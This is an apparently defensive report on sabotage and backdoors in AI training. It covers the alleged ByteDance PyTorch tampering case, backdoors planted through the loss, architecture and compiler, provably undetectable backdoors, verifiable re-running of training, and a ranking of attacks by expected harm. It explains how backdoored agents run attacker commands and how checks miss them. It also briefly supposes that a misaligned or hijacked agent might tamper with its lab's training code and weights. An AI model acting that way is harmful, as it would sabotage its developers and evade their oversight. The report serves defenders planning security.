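According to the statement, the sabotage then moved to Goku, a much larger video-generation project. Training stopped every two or three days at first, and later every two or three hours. The loss often spiked, and staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the cause. The colleagues blame changes to PyTorch that pushed the model towards larger errors while the monitoring tools showed normal values. Other changes took effect rarely and at random, so a machine that failed in the cluster worked properly when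 engineers tested it alone. Tian allegedly attended the troubleshooting meetings and adjusted the code in response to what he heard.

Large training runs fail often enough to hide this kind of sabotage. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 800 GPUs would stop about every two and a half days. Goku reportedly ran on several hundred GPUs, so its early failures would have looked normal. Even when it was stopping every two or three hours, which is abnormal for a cluster that size, the engineers looked for faulty hardware and software.

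The discovery was partly luck. On 30 July, someone examining an unreliable machine noticed that its copy of PyTorch had been changed. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, colleagues found scripts in his personal directory that matched the faults.

This detailed account comes from one side, and Tian had not answered it by mid-October 2026. 虎嗅网 points out that stopping one person's jobs wouldn't explain scripts that quietly misdirect training. That objection is fair if the scripts are genuine and his. By the company's dates, the interference may have lasted up to two months before anyone identified it. By the colleagues' dates, it lasted more than four months, and by Tian's, about ten days.

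The longer accounts describe damage that was visible almost from the start, so a loss curve or benchmark would not have helped the team much more than a reason to suspect a person. 虎嗅网 notes that the company's security staff were watching for outside intruders and data leaks. Routinely comparing each machine's installed libraries with the official release would have caught the altered PyTorch files, provided the intruder couldn't also change the comparison program.

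### Backdoors from the loss, the architecture and the compiler

The alleged changes at ByteDance only made models worse. Training code can also plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, did this by altering the part of the program that computes the loss. As training runs, their code makes poisoned copies of some examples in memory and scores the model on the attacker's task as well as the real one:

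total loss = a × (loss on the real task) + b × (loss on the attacker's task)

The code chooses a and b automatically so that the model learns both tasks. The attacker doesn't need to see the data, the training run or the finished model. In one demonstration, changing a single pixel made an image classifier give the answer the attacker had chosen. In another, a model that rated film reviews gave a positive rating to any review that mentioned a particular name. The attacker can also add a term that penalises whatever a known detector looks for.

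A filter on the training data finds nothing, because the poisoned examples are never saved to disk. The log can look normal too, if the altered program reports only the loss on the real task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest comparing the calculations the program performs with a trusted record of those it should perform.

An attacker can instead alter the model's architecture, the code that defines how its layers connect. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2023) added a path from input to output that responds to a chosen pattern. This backdoor doesn't depend on what the model learned, so it survives retraining from scratch, and comparing the weights with a clean copy wouldn't reveal it.

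The extra path should be visible in the architecture's code, but people often miss it. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford et al., 2024) found that machine learning developers identified the suspicious components in only 37% of cases. Language models did better, which suggests that having one review the code would be an easy additional check.

An insider can also attack later, through the compiler, which translates a finished model into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford and colleagues inserted a backdoor during this translation. The data, architecture and original weights are clean, so auditing them doesn't reveal the backdoor. A developer would have to examine the compiled program or rebuild it with a compiler from a trusted source.

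Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen et al., 2025) describes models prepared so that their triggers did nothing until the models were compiled, much like the backdoors that appear only after quantisation. After compilation, the attack worked on every triggered input, across six models and three commercial compilers. Most of the research on these three routes used image classifiers and fairly small text models, so it is better evidence about which checks fail than about how easily someone could attack a frontier model.

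### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tests might seem to be the answer, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a limit on what tests can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect. For any test D that runs in a reasonable time:

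|P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

Here ε becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. "Reasonable time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. A test that meets this description is almost equally likely to flag either model, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

One version of the proof applies to any classifier, but only against testers who can run the model but not inspect it. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden, valid digital signature. If there is one, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it answers normally. The attacker can hide a signature in an image with changes too small to see. A tester who found an input on which the original and altered models differed would have forged a signature, and the proof relies on the assumption that nobody can forge signatures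 efficiently. Developers rely on the same assumption when they sign finished models.

If each guess had one chance in 2^128 of being a valid signature, someone who made a billion guesses a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of setting off the backdoor.

An inspector who reads the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. Another version of the proof removes this weakness, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. To detect the pattern, even someone with all the weights and the training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one kind of network, the problem is related to the lattice problems used in some newer encryption. For another, it is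 a version of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and it doesn't extend to ordinary large language models, though later research has come closer to them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to deeper networks whose owner has deliberately scrambled them with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a backdoor built into a transformer, the design behind most language models. An inspector with full access to the weights can't work out how to trigger this backdoor but may notice that something strange is there, so the guarantee is weaker than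 undetectability.

Defenders may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and combining the answers, which would destroy a hidden signature. This works only if the noise is strong enough to disrupt the trigger but too weak to change the right answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that a defender can remove even undetectable backdoors when the right answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear function. Both ideas seem hard to apply to open-ended text, where one changed word can reverse the meaning of a request.

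The alternative is to check the training process instead of the finished model. In the proof for simple networks, the malicious trainer follows the correct procedure and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, so an auditor who repeated the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that the random numbers must come from the auditor or from several independent parties, or that the trainer must prove the numbers were drawn correctly.

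### Re-running parts of training

A hash check needs a fixed reference, and training changes the weights at every step. In the simplest method, each weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A basic training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight, where the gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. If the weight is 0.90, the learning rate 0.1 and the gradient 0.2, the new weight should be 0.88. If an insider has changed the minus sign in the code to a plus, it will be 0.92. Developers can save a hash of the weights after every step to detect later changes to the stored weights, but they can't use it to tell whether the step itself was correct, because they don't know the correct hash in advance. To check the step, they have to repeat the calculation from 0.90 using correct code.

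As with quantisation, honest repetitions of a training run can differ slightly because of rounding. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences by calculating at higher precision and recording how the trainer rounded borderline numbers. They got identical results on three types of GPU, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters. The alternative is to accept small differences, but an insider might then be able to hide an attack among them.

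*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning done by a cloud provider. The client supplies the data and settings but isn't allowed to see the model. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the client their hashes. The client then picks blocks to check, ideally after training has finished, so that the provider can't predict the choice. A protected area of the provider's processor, which even the provider can't alter, recalculates those blocks and reports whether the results match.

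Jin and colleagues found that successful attacks on the weights, both backdoors and attacks on particular answers, needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the numerical differences between honest calculations. In the example above, a reversed sign would shift the weight by 0.04, which would be hard to mistake for rounding. An attacker might still try to divide a change into tiny ones spread over thousands of steps, and comparing the total size of an attack with the error in one block doesn't rule this out.

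The client also has to check the right block. As with a quantised file, checking a random sample works better the more blocks the attack affects. A client that checks a tenth of all blocks has a 90% chance of catching an attack that affects 22 of them. Jin and colleagues calculate that 1,401 poisoned examples would affect at least 22 of the blocks that read the training data. A change to the weights can be confined to one block, and the chance of detection then equals the share of blocks checked. For an edit to 10% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, the chance was 50% when the client checked half the blocks. An edit like Lazarus, confined to the last layer at a single step, would be equally hard to catch by sampling.

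Recording all this made training 11% to 28% slower for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% slower for an 8-billion-parameter one, depending on the size of the blocks. Even with the largest blocks, training the 14-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples produced 179 gigabytes of records. At that rate, a million examples would produce about 87 terabytes, so pre-training would need much sparser records.

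AFTUNE protects a client against a dishonest provider, so a company would have to adapt it to protect itself against its own staff. The machine that repeats the calculation would need a clean copy of the training code that the people who run the cluster could not access. Spot checks could then have exposed altered weight updates like those alleged at ByteDance, but not interference that only made a run stall. They would also miss a malicious change that an insider had got into the approved code, because both machines would run it and produce the same result.

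## How the attacks compare in access, harm and detectability

Repeating part of a training run exposes sabotage only if the developer has a clean copy of the code. Checks for the other five kinds of attack also depend on the defender already having something, such as the training data, an untampered log or a trusted copy of the model.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Sabotage or subversion | Evidence it leaves | What the defender must already hold | Main gap in the check |
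|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | Ability to publish text that a crawler collects | Both | Poisoned documents in the stored dataset | The full training data and an idea of what to look for | Ordinary-looking prose gets past filters |
| Poisoned post-training data | A job at the developer or a data supplier; users have far less influence | Both | A pattern across many harmless examples | The data, with a record of who or what wrote each example | No single example has to look wrong |
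| Damage to weights | Write access to the weights, or a program on the same graphics card | Sabotage | Zeros, a higher loss or lower test scores | Honest records of earlier losses and scores, or a trusted hash | Noise can harm a skill more than the loss; flipped bits leave the file unchanged |
| Small targeted edits | Write access to the weights | Mostly subversion | A few unusual neurons, or slight changes to many weights | A trusted copy, or knowledge of the trace | Without a copy, detectors cover known kinds of edit and also flag clean models |
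| Replaced components | Write access to released files, the serving machine or the prompt; or a convincing fake upload | Both | A mismatch with the signed manifest | A complete manifest and the right public key | Converted copies often have no reference; a check at loading misses later changes |
| Sabotaged training code | Write access to the training program, its libraries or the compiler | Both | Altered code, odd failures, or weights that a clean re-run doesn't reproduce | Clean code, the original data and random numbers, and the means to repeat the work | The effects resemble ordinary faults |

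### Wide access usually means less control

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that need internal access to an AI company from those that don't. Attacks on weights can be of either kind. An attacker needs internal access to alter the model a company serves, but anyone can edit a copy of an open model and upload it for others to download. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the weights, not the victim's agent program, system prompt or computer. The attacker also doesn't need the computing power for full training. Outsiders can therefore attempt targeted edits as well as data poisoning, although they can't choose who will download the result.

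An outsider who poisons web pages could affect a leading company's model, but has little control over the outcome. A data supplier is more certain of getting poisoned text into the training data. Someone who edits or replaces a finished model has the most control, because they can test the altered model first.

The kind of harm an attacker can do depends partly on how much control they have over the model's behavior. Pruning, noise and stray bit flips can make a model worse, but they don't make it act on anyone's behalf. Poisoned pre-training data can plant a command, but Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed one. They leave open whether the same method could produce a coding agent that writes a different subtle flaw into each project. An attacker who plans to swap the model for another could train the substitute to do this directly.

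A small change can do a lot of harm. Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage depends more on an agent's permissions than on the size of the edit. If an agent can read passwords and use the network, a backdoor that makes it run a short command may be enough to steal them. The same backdoor in a chatbot with no tools would only print the command on the screen.

### What the three kinds of check catch

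An identity check detects any change made to a model or dataset after approval, however small, but it can't detect earlier tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend rehashing stored datasets periodically, which would catch examples an insider added after the developer approved the data, but not a poisoned web page already in the approved version.

Behavioural tests catch damage if they cover the damaged skill, but they catch a backdoor only if the trigger appears. Suppose a share f of test sessions contains the trigger, the attack success rate is s, and the developer runs n independent sessions. Then:

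chance of setting off the backdoor at least once = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n

In one of the main Lazarus tests, the trigger was a string that already appeared in about half of the agents' sessions. With f = 0.5 and s = 0.99, ten sessions would set off the backdoor at least once about 99.9% of the time, and the developer would then only have to notice the strange command. Such a common trigger is convenient for an experiment but would be a poor choice for a real attacker. If the trigger appeared in one session in 10,000, even 1,000 sessions would fail to set off the backdoor about 91% of the time. For a string of rare punctuation marks like the one Hu and colleagues used, f would probably be zero, and running more tests wouldn't help.

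Weight inspection works best on the kinds of edits researchers have already studied, and it also flags some clean models. The combined Lazarus detector scored the edited checkpoint higher in about 98% of possible pairs of one edited and one clean checkpoint. A stricter threshold than Zeng and colleagues chose would reduce its false alarms but might miss more edits.

Filters for training data also depend on a recognisable trace, and knowing the attacker's method evidently helps only if the poison carries one. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two older attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers. When they gave an AI judge the code the attacker used, it removed all 1,035 disguised examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones in each case. But the fully informed judge in the Phantom Transfer tests missed almost all of the poison.

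Severe pruning of an approved model should fail all three kinds of check. A backdoor can pass all three if it entered through web text or approved training code, has a rare trigger and leaves no known trace in the weights. The developer may still find the cause in the stored text or code.

### Where the IAPS argument holds

Banerjee and Aarne's argument is strongest for crude damage. Zeros are easy to count, and strong noise raises the loss enough for a developer with accurate records to notice. A careless targeted edit is just as visible. Moderate noise is a partial exception, because testing the model's skills may reveal it better than the loss does.

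For careful edits and swaps, the argument holds only if the defender keeps a trusted copy, or at least its hash, and compares the model with it. Without that reference, an edit may be the harder of the two to notice, because it can leave almost all of the original model's behaviour unchanged.

The argument doesn't settle how to treat sabotage of training code, which Banerjee and Aarne left outside the scope of their report. Altered code can produce almost any of the other attacks, so how easily a developer can detect the result depends on what the code does.

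### Four questions behind "easy to detect"

Calling an attack easy to detect doesn't specify who is looking for it, what they can compare the model with, whether they find the change before it does harm, or whether anyone runs the check.

The same seven-neuron edit can be trivial for one person to find and very hard for another. The company that made the model can detect the change in minutes by comparing the file's hash with the original's. Someone who downloads a quantised copy usually has no matching reference file to compare it with and has to rely on imperfect detectors. A customer who uses the model online has no file to inspect. Inside the company, the person responsible for the check may also be the attacker. The former intern whom ByteDance sued had legitimate access to its systems, and TechNode (2024) reported that the alleged tampering affected a research project in the company's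 commercialisation technology team.

Even a defender with full access needs a reference that the attacker couldn't change. Banerjee gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges by altering how they ran while showing operators normal readings. An attacker who can write to a loss log can mislead engineers in the same way. For training, Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, gradients, random numbers and data at every step, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes. Saving just the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take an exabyte (a million terabytes). Developers would have to save far fewer snapshots, and an attacker could then tamper with the model between them.

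Discovering an attack helps more the earlier it happens. If a developer finds a damaged checkpoint before using it, the loss may be only a few hours of computing. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional attack on a coding agent. The developer discovers the attack nine months after software companies and government agencies started using the agent. By then, nobody can tell which of the code the agent wrote is safe, and replacing the model doesn't repair that code.

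Defenders can prevent some of this harm without detecting the attack. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting what it can reach and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures work whether the backdoor came from data, weights or code. They are much less useful against a biased intelligence briefing or a subtle bug in a program the agent was asked to write, because neither requires a forbidden command. A developer could also try to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that seem unused and then retraining the model. Zeng and colleagues consider the neurons they edited candidates for this treatment but haven't shown that it would remove the command.

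Finally, a check can detect an attack only if someone runs it. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip even simple checks, and accounts of the ByteDance case suggest that engineers can spend months looking for faults before they compare the installed code with the official version. The small number of known attacks isn't good evidence that developers are catching attacks. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to, so the most successful operations are the least likely to become public.

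### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Two of the experiments produced a success rate of 64%, but they measured very different things. Fogel and colleagues measured the share of 50 harmful requests that a backdoored model complied with when the trigger was present. They wrapped every request in a jailbreak and did not count answers that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful. Draganov and colleagues measured how often GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite after they had randomly removed a tenth of the poisoned data. When they also accepted related answers such as "Christianity", the rate rose to 88%.

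The figures for agents aren't comparable either. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. Zeng and colleagues' 98.8% is the share of recorded sessions in which the model predicted every token of a harmless test command, with the correct earlier tokens supplied each time. Also, only Zeng and colleagues' attacker could test the attack on a finished model and adjust it.

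An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often the model complies without the trigger. In another test, Fogel and colleagues added a similar memory table to an older DeepSeek model. The backdoored version complied with 79.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 23.9% without it. On one set of requests to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the rates were 47.8% and 0.9%. The trigger therefore added about 56 percentage points for DeepSeek and 47 for Qwen, a much smaller gap than the one between 79.5% and 47.8%.

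Detection rates have the same problem, because some count models and others count training examples. The Lazarus detector flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints, while a filter based on word frequencies flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples. That filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, and the rates for two clean datasets could easily differ by as much, so the higher rate doesn't show that a dataset was poisoned. A filter with the same low rate could still be useful if it never flagged clean data, since a few hundred flagged examples would reveal that something was wrong.

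The experiments also don't show which attack will become more dangerous as models grow. Draganov and colleagues tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour each of 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more figures in the largest, 27-billion-parameter model than in the two smaller ones. Experiments on poisoned pre-training data gave conflicting results about the effect of size. A fair comparison would give each attacker the same model, goal and budget, and each defender the same records. Tanveer's small comparison of a direct edit and a poisoned fine-tune came closest to this.

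## How developers can rank the attacks

Although the published success rates can't be ranked, developers still have to decide what to protect first. They can do this by estimating the expected harm of each attack:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance it succeeds × chance it stays undetected until it does harm × size of the harm

The first chance covers a fixed period, such as the development of one model. Each later chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The harm can be measured in any unit, as long as the developer uses the same one throughout. Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks on pre-training data mainly by access and weight changes mainly by detection, whereas the formula applies the same four questions to every attack.

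### An easy check that nobody has installed

The table compares poisoned pre-training data with an insider's edit to the weights. The numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured them at a leading AI company.

| Attack | Attempt | Success | Undetected | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.0 |
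| Insider's weight edit, no hash check | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 2.43 |
| Insider's weight edit, with hash check | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.135 |

Many outsiders can try to poison web text, but most attempts fail. An insider who edited the weights would probably succeed, though few insiders would try. The hash check has a 5% chance of missing the edit because the insider might make it before anyone approves the file.

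Without the check, the weight edit ranks first, because being easy to detect lowers the remaining risk only once someone runs the check. A developer who ranks weight edits last because they are easy to detect, and therefore spends nothing on detecting them, would leave the larger of the two risks in place.

Easy detection is a reason to install the check early. The check removes about 2.3 units of expected harm, while a better data filter that halved the success rate of poisoning would remove 1.0. If the check took one week of an engineer's time and the filter took twenty, the check would remove 2.3 units per week of work and the filter 0.05. Developers should therefore rank defences by the harm they remove per week of work, as well as attacks by the harm they could do.

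Before the check, a small error in the estimates could change the ranking. The two attacks would tie if poisoning succeeded 6.1% of the time instead of 5%. After the check, poisoning is about 15 times as harmful as the edit, so only a large error would reverse the ranking.

Running the check on only half of releases raises the chance of missing the edit to 0.475 and the expected harm to 1.28. Both figures are the same if the check always runs but half of the insiders who can edit the weights can also replace the stored hash. Keeping those two permissions separate is therefore as important as running the check.

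Attackers also adapt to new defences, so developers need to revise their estimates after adding each one. Suppose every insider who would have edited the weights turns to post-training data instead, with a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.8 chance of staying undetected. The expected harm from these insiders is then 1.44, so the check has removed about 1.0 unit of harm rather than 2.3.

### How likely is an attempt?

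The chance of an attempt is the hardest term to estimate. Banerjee and Aarne rate it only in words, calling states the most likely attackers and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. But they think states are unlikely to sabotage models until AI becomes central to weapons development, which they think could happen soon. The threat of prosecution may deter insiders, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

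Past incidents help a little in estimating how likely an attack is. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice but lists three real cases. Users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, and caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release, so a developer that trains on its users' conversations should assume a higher chance of an attempt. None of the cases involved the pre-training of a large language model, so they can't confirm or refute the 0.5 in the table.

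### Why the car industry stopped multiplying ratings

Engineers have long ranked faults in a similar way, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 10 means the fault is very hard to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then deals with the highest numbers first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s.

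Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the ratings is mathematically unsound. The ratings only rank faults. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The product can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and some of those values come from 24 different combinations of ratings.

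The effect of a one-point change in one rating also depends on the other ratings. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity, the first rating, by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

Ratings would also distort the comparison of attacks on models. A team might rate the difficulty of detecting an insider's edit as 9 without a hash check and 2 with one. The check would then reduce the risk priority number by a factor of 4.5, but it reduces the expected harm in the worked example by a factor of 18.

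Barsalou gives an example of two very different faults that the method ranks equally, because each fault's scores multiply to 120. One threatens lives but is easy to detect, so it might score 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Customers would barely notice the other, but nobody tests for it, so it might score 2, 6 and 10.

In June 2019, the US and German car industry associations published a joint handbook to replace their separate manuals (AIAG, 2019). One of the main changes was that an "action priority" replaced the risk priority number, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Engineers now look up the three ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least, so the life-threatening fault gets a high priority and the barely noticeable one gets a low priority. If the priority is high, the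 team must act or record a strong justification for not acting.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to compare the new method with a rule of acting whenever the product of the ratings is 100 or more. Acting on the new method's high and medium priorities required no more actions than that rule, and acting only on high priorities required fewer.

The car industry's approach gives detection the least weight, which is almost the reverse of Banerjee and Aarne's. The expected-harm formula lies between the two, giving detection the same weight as the other terms. Equal weight is reasonable only if the developer has good evidence that its checks work, because an attacker, unlike a faulty brake, can interfere with the inspection. For harm that a developer can't undo, such as flaws spread through thousands of customers' programs, it would be safer to follow the car industry and require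 a defence however easy the attack seems to detect.

Using probabilities avoids the mathematical problem, because a chance of 0.4 is twice a chance of 0.2, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams use FMEA to examine how staff gave two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine incidents were of kinds that the teams had missed, and seven of those were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The teams' ratings of how often failures occurred also had little relation to the number of reports, although staff may not have reported every incident.

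A company's list of attacks could have similar gaps. Barsalou notes that FMEA deals poorly with failures that have several causes, and attackers can deliberately combine methods. For example, an insider might weaken a data filter so that an outsider's poisoned data gets through. Developers should assess such combinations separately, because an attack that is unlikely to succeed alone may be much more likely to succeed with help.

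### A laboratory that trains from scratch

A laboratory that trains its own models can inspect the data, the code and the weights, so it has the most checks to choose from. It should start with those that take little effort, such as verifying signed checkpoints at every stage, hashing approved datasets, comparing installed libraries with the official releases and requiring a second person to approve changes to the system prompt. The table extends the worked example to all six kinds of attack, assuming these checks are running. The numbers are again assumptions.

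| Attack | Attempt | Success | Undetected | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned post-training data | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Poisoned pre-training data | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Sabotaged training code | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Replaced components | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Small targeted edits | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.135 |
| Pruning, noise and bit flips | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.01 |

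Post-training data ranks first because suppliers and insiders can put examples directly into it, and filters missed nearly all of the poison in the Phantom Transfer experiments. Pre-training data ranks so close behind that the order means little. If web poisoning succeeded 6% of the time instead of 5%, the two would tie. If someone proved that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful backdoor in a frontier model, pre-training data would clearly rank first.

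Sabotaged training code ranks third because comparing libraries with official releases would expose a change like the one alleged at ByteDance, but not malicious code that had passed review. The estimated 0.5 chance of missing the sabotage may be too low. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that code with too much access to data could silently poison it during training, which it calls "exceedingly difficult to detect". If the chance were 0.9, the expected harm would be 2.16, and sabotaged code would rank above attacks on pre-training data. Google recommends giving each training job access only to the data it needs. It also recommends recording which version of the training software produced each model, so that a company that later discovers a compromised library can identify the affected models.

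Replaced components rank above targeted edits because an attacker might swap something the signed manifest leaves out, such as the system prompt. Crude damage ranks last because it is easy to notice and rarely makes a model act for the attacker.

With these checks running, the order is close to Banerjee and Aarne's, with both kinds of data poisoning at the top and weight changes near the bottom. Without them, targeted edits would return to 2.43 and rank first. The order would also change if the laboratory let AI agents modify its training systems. A misaligned or hijacked agent could then try to tamper with code, weights and post-training data without a human insider, which would make such attempts more likely.

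### A firm that adapts a downloaded model

A firm that fine-tunes an open model usually can't inspect the original training data, and it may get the weights from a stranger. If it downloads a quantised copy made by a third party, a reasonable order is:

1. replaced or imitation models
2. small targeted edits to the copy
3. poisoned fine-tuning data
4. sabotaged fine-tuning code
5. poison inherited from the original model's training
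6. pruning, noise and bit flips.

Replaced models and targeted edits are at the top because the firm has no reference file to check the copy against. The firm can fix this at little expense by downloading the original, verifying the developer's signature and doing the quantisation itself. Both attacks then fall to near the bottom of the list, and the firm's own fine-tuning data becomes the main concern, particularly if some of it comes from customers or outside suppliers.

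If the original developer doesn't sign its models, the firm has to rely on weaker checks. For models from less trusted sources, OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, suggests examining the file before loading it, because some formats can carry malicious programs. It also recommends listing the model's layers to look for unexpected ones, and running the model in isolation while watching for unusual network activity. These checks can catch malware and some architectural backdoors, but they would probably miss an edit like Lazarus, which changes only the values of ordinary weights.

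Inherited poison can be harmful, but it ranks low because the firm can do little about it. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and safety training, so the firm can't assume that its own training will remove them. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations to seek formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because a developer that had unwittingly trained on poisoned text could honestly sign it. If the developer published its training data, the firm could search it for poison, and inherited poison should then rank higher.

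### A firm that uses a model through an interface

A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot check its weights or training data. The provider largely determines how likely an attack is to succeed and to stay undetected, but the customer can still limit the harm, for example by restricting an agent's permissions. If that cut the harm from every attack by four-fifths, the total expected harm from the six attacks in the laboratory's table would fall from about 6.0 to about 1.2.

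After restricting permissions, the customer should deal with replaced components, because it controls some of them. It can keep approved versions of its own system prompts and settings, and check that the running system uses them. OWASP also warns that providers may update a model without announcing it. A customer can ask for a fixed version and repeat a saved set of test questions after any change. The results may reveal that something changed, but they won't show whether the change was malicious.

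Poisoned data, targeted edits and sabotaged training code that plants a backdoor come next, as a single group, because they can produce the same behaviour and a customer who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. For important decisions, the customer can compare answers from two companies' models, although both companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Damage that only makes the model worse comes last, because ordinary tests should reveal it and the customer can switch to another provider.

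If the provider let the customer fine-tune the model through the interface, the customer's own training data would move to first place, as it does for a firm that has verified its downloaded model. If the model only wrote advice for people to read, comparing several models would be more useful than restricting permissions.

### What current guidance and law require

Official guidance describes many of these checks but doesn't help developers much in choosing between them. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how each organisation uses AI. It also leaves attacks on the computers that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity guidance, so a developer working only from the taxonomy could overlook them.

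NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a large training set may be very difficult, and it calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem". It therefore advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that a malicious output does little damage.

The NSA gives more specific guidance about data. It tells organisations to record where data came from in a signed log that no one can alter unnoticed, and to hash data in storage and in transit. The original data should carry a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the new version. This includes data for fine-tuning and other post-training. Such records would make it much harder for an insider to add examples secretly and would help investigators trace poison to its source. They wouldn't stop a supplier from signing poisoned examples that look harmless.

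OWASP covers the widest range of attacks. It divides model poisoning into poisoned data, tampering inside the development environment and poisoned models from suppliers. It recommends recording the hash of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before deployment and at every update. For system prompts and reward functions, it advises having different people write, review and deploy each change. It also suggests watching for changes made to data outside office hours. If xAI had applied this precaution to prompts, it might have drawn attention to the change made to Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m.

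OWASP also recommends keeping an inventory of every model, dataset and library in a system, but warns that an inventory "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate".

OWASP links its descriptions to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The linked entries cover poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets and compromising the supply chain. Shared names help companies recognise when they have seen the same attack, but each company still has to estimate how likely that attack is.

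NIST is preparing sets of security controls for training data, model weights and configuration settings, which may give developers more detailed guidance. Its January 2026 draft outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists a volume for AI developers as the fourth in the planned series. That volume could partly fulfill Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation that NIST write voluntary security frameworks for protecting AI systems throughout their development.

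California's SB 53 makes some of this a legal duty. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the safety frameworks it requires must describe how a developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. A duty to describe these protections is weaker than a duty to meet a set standard.

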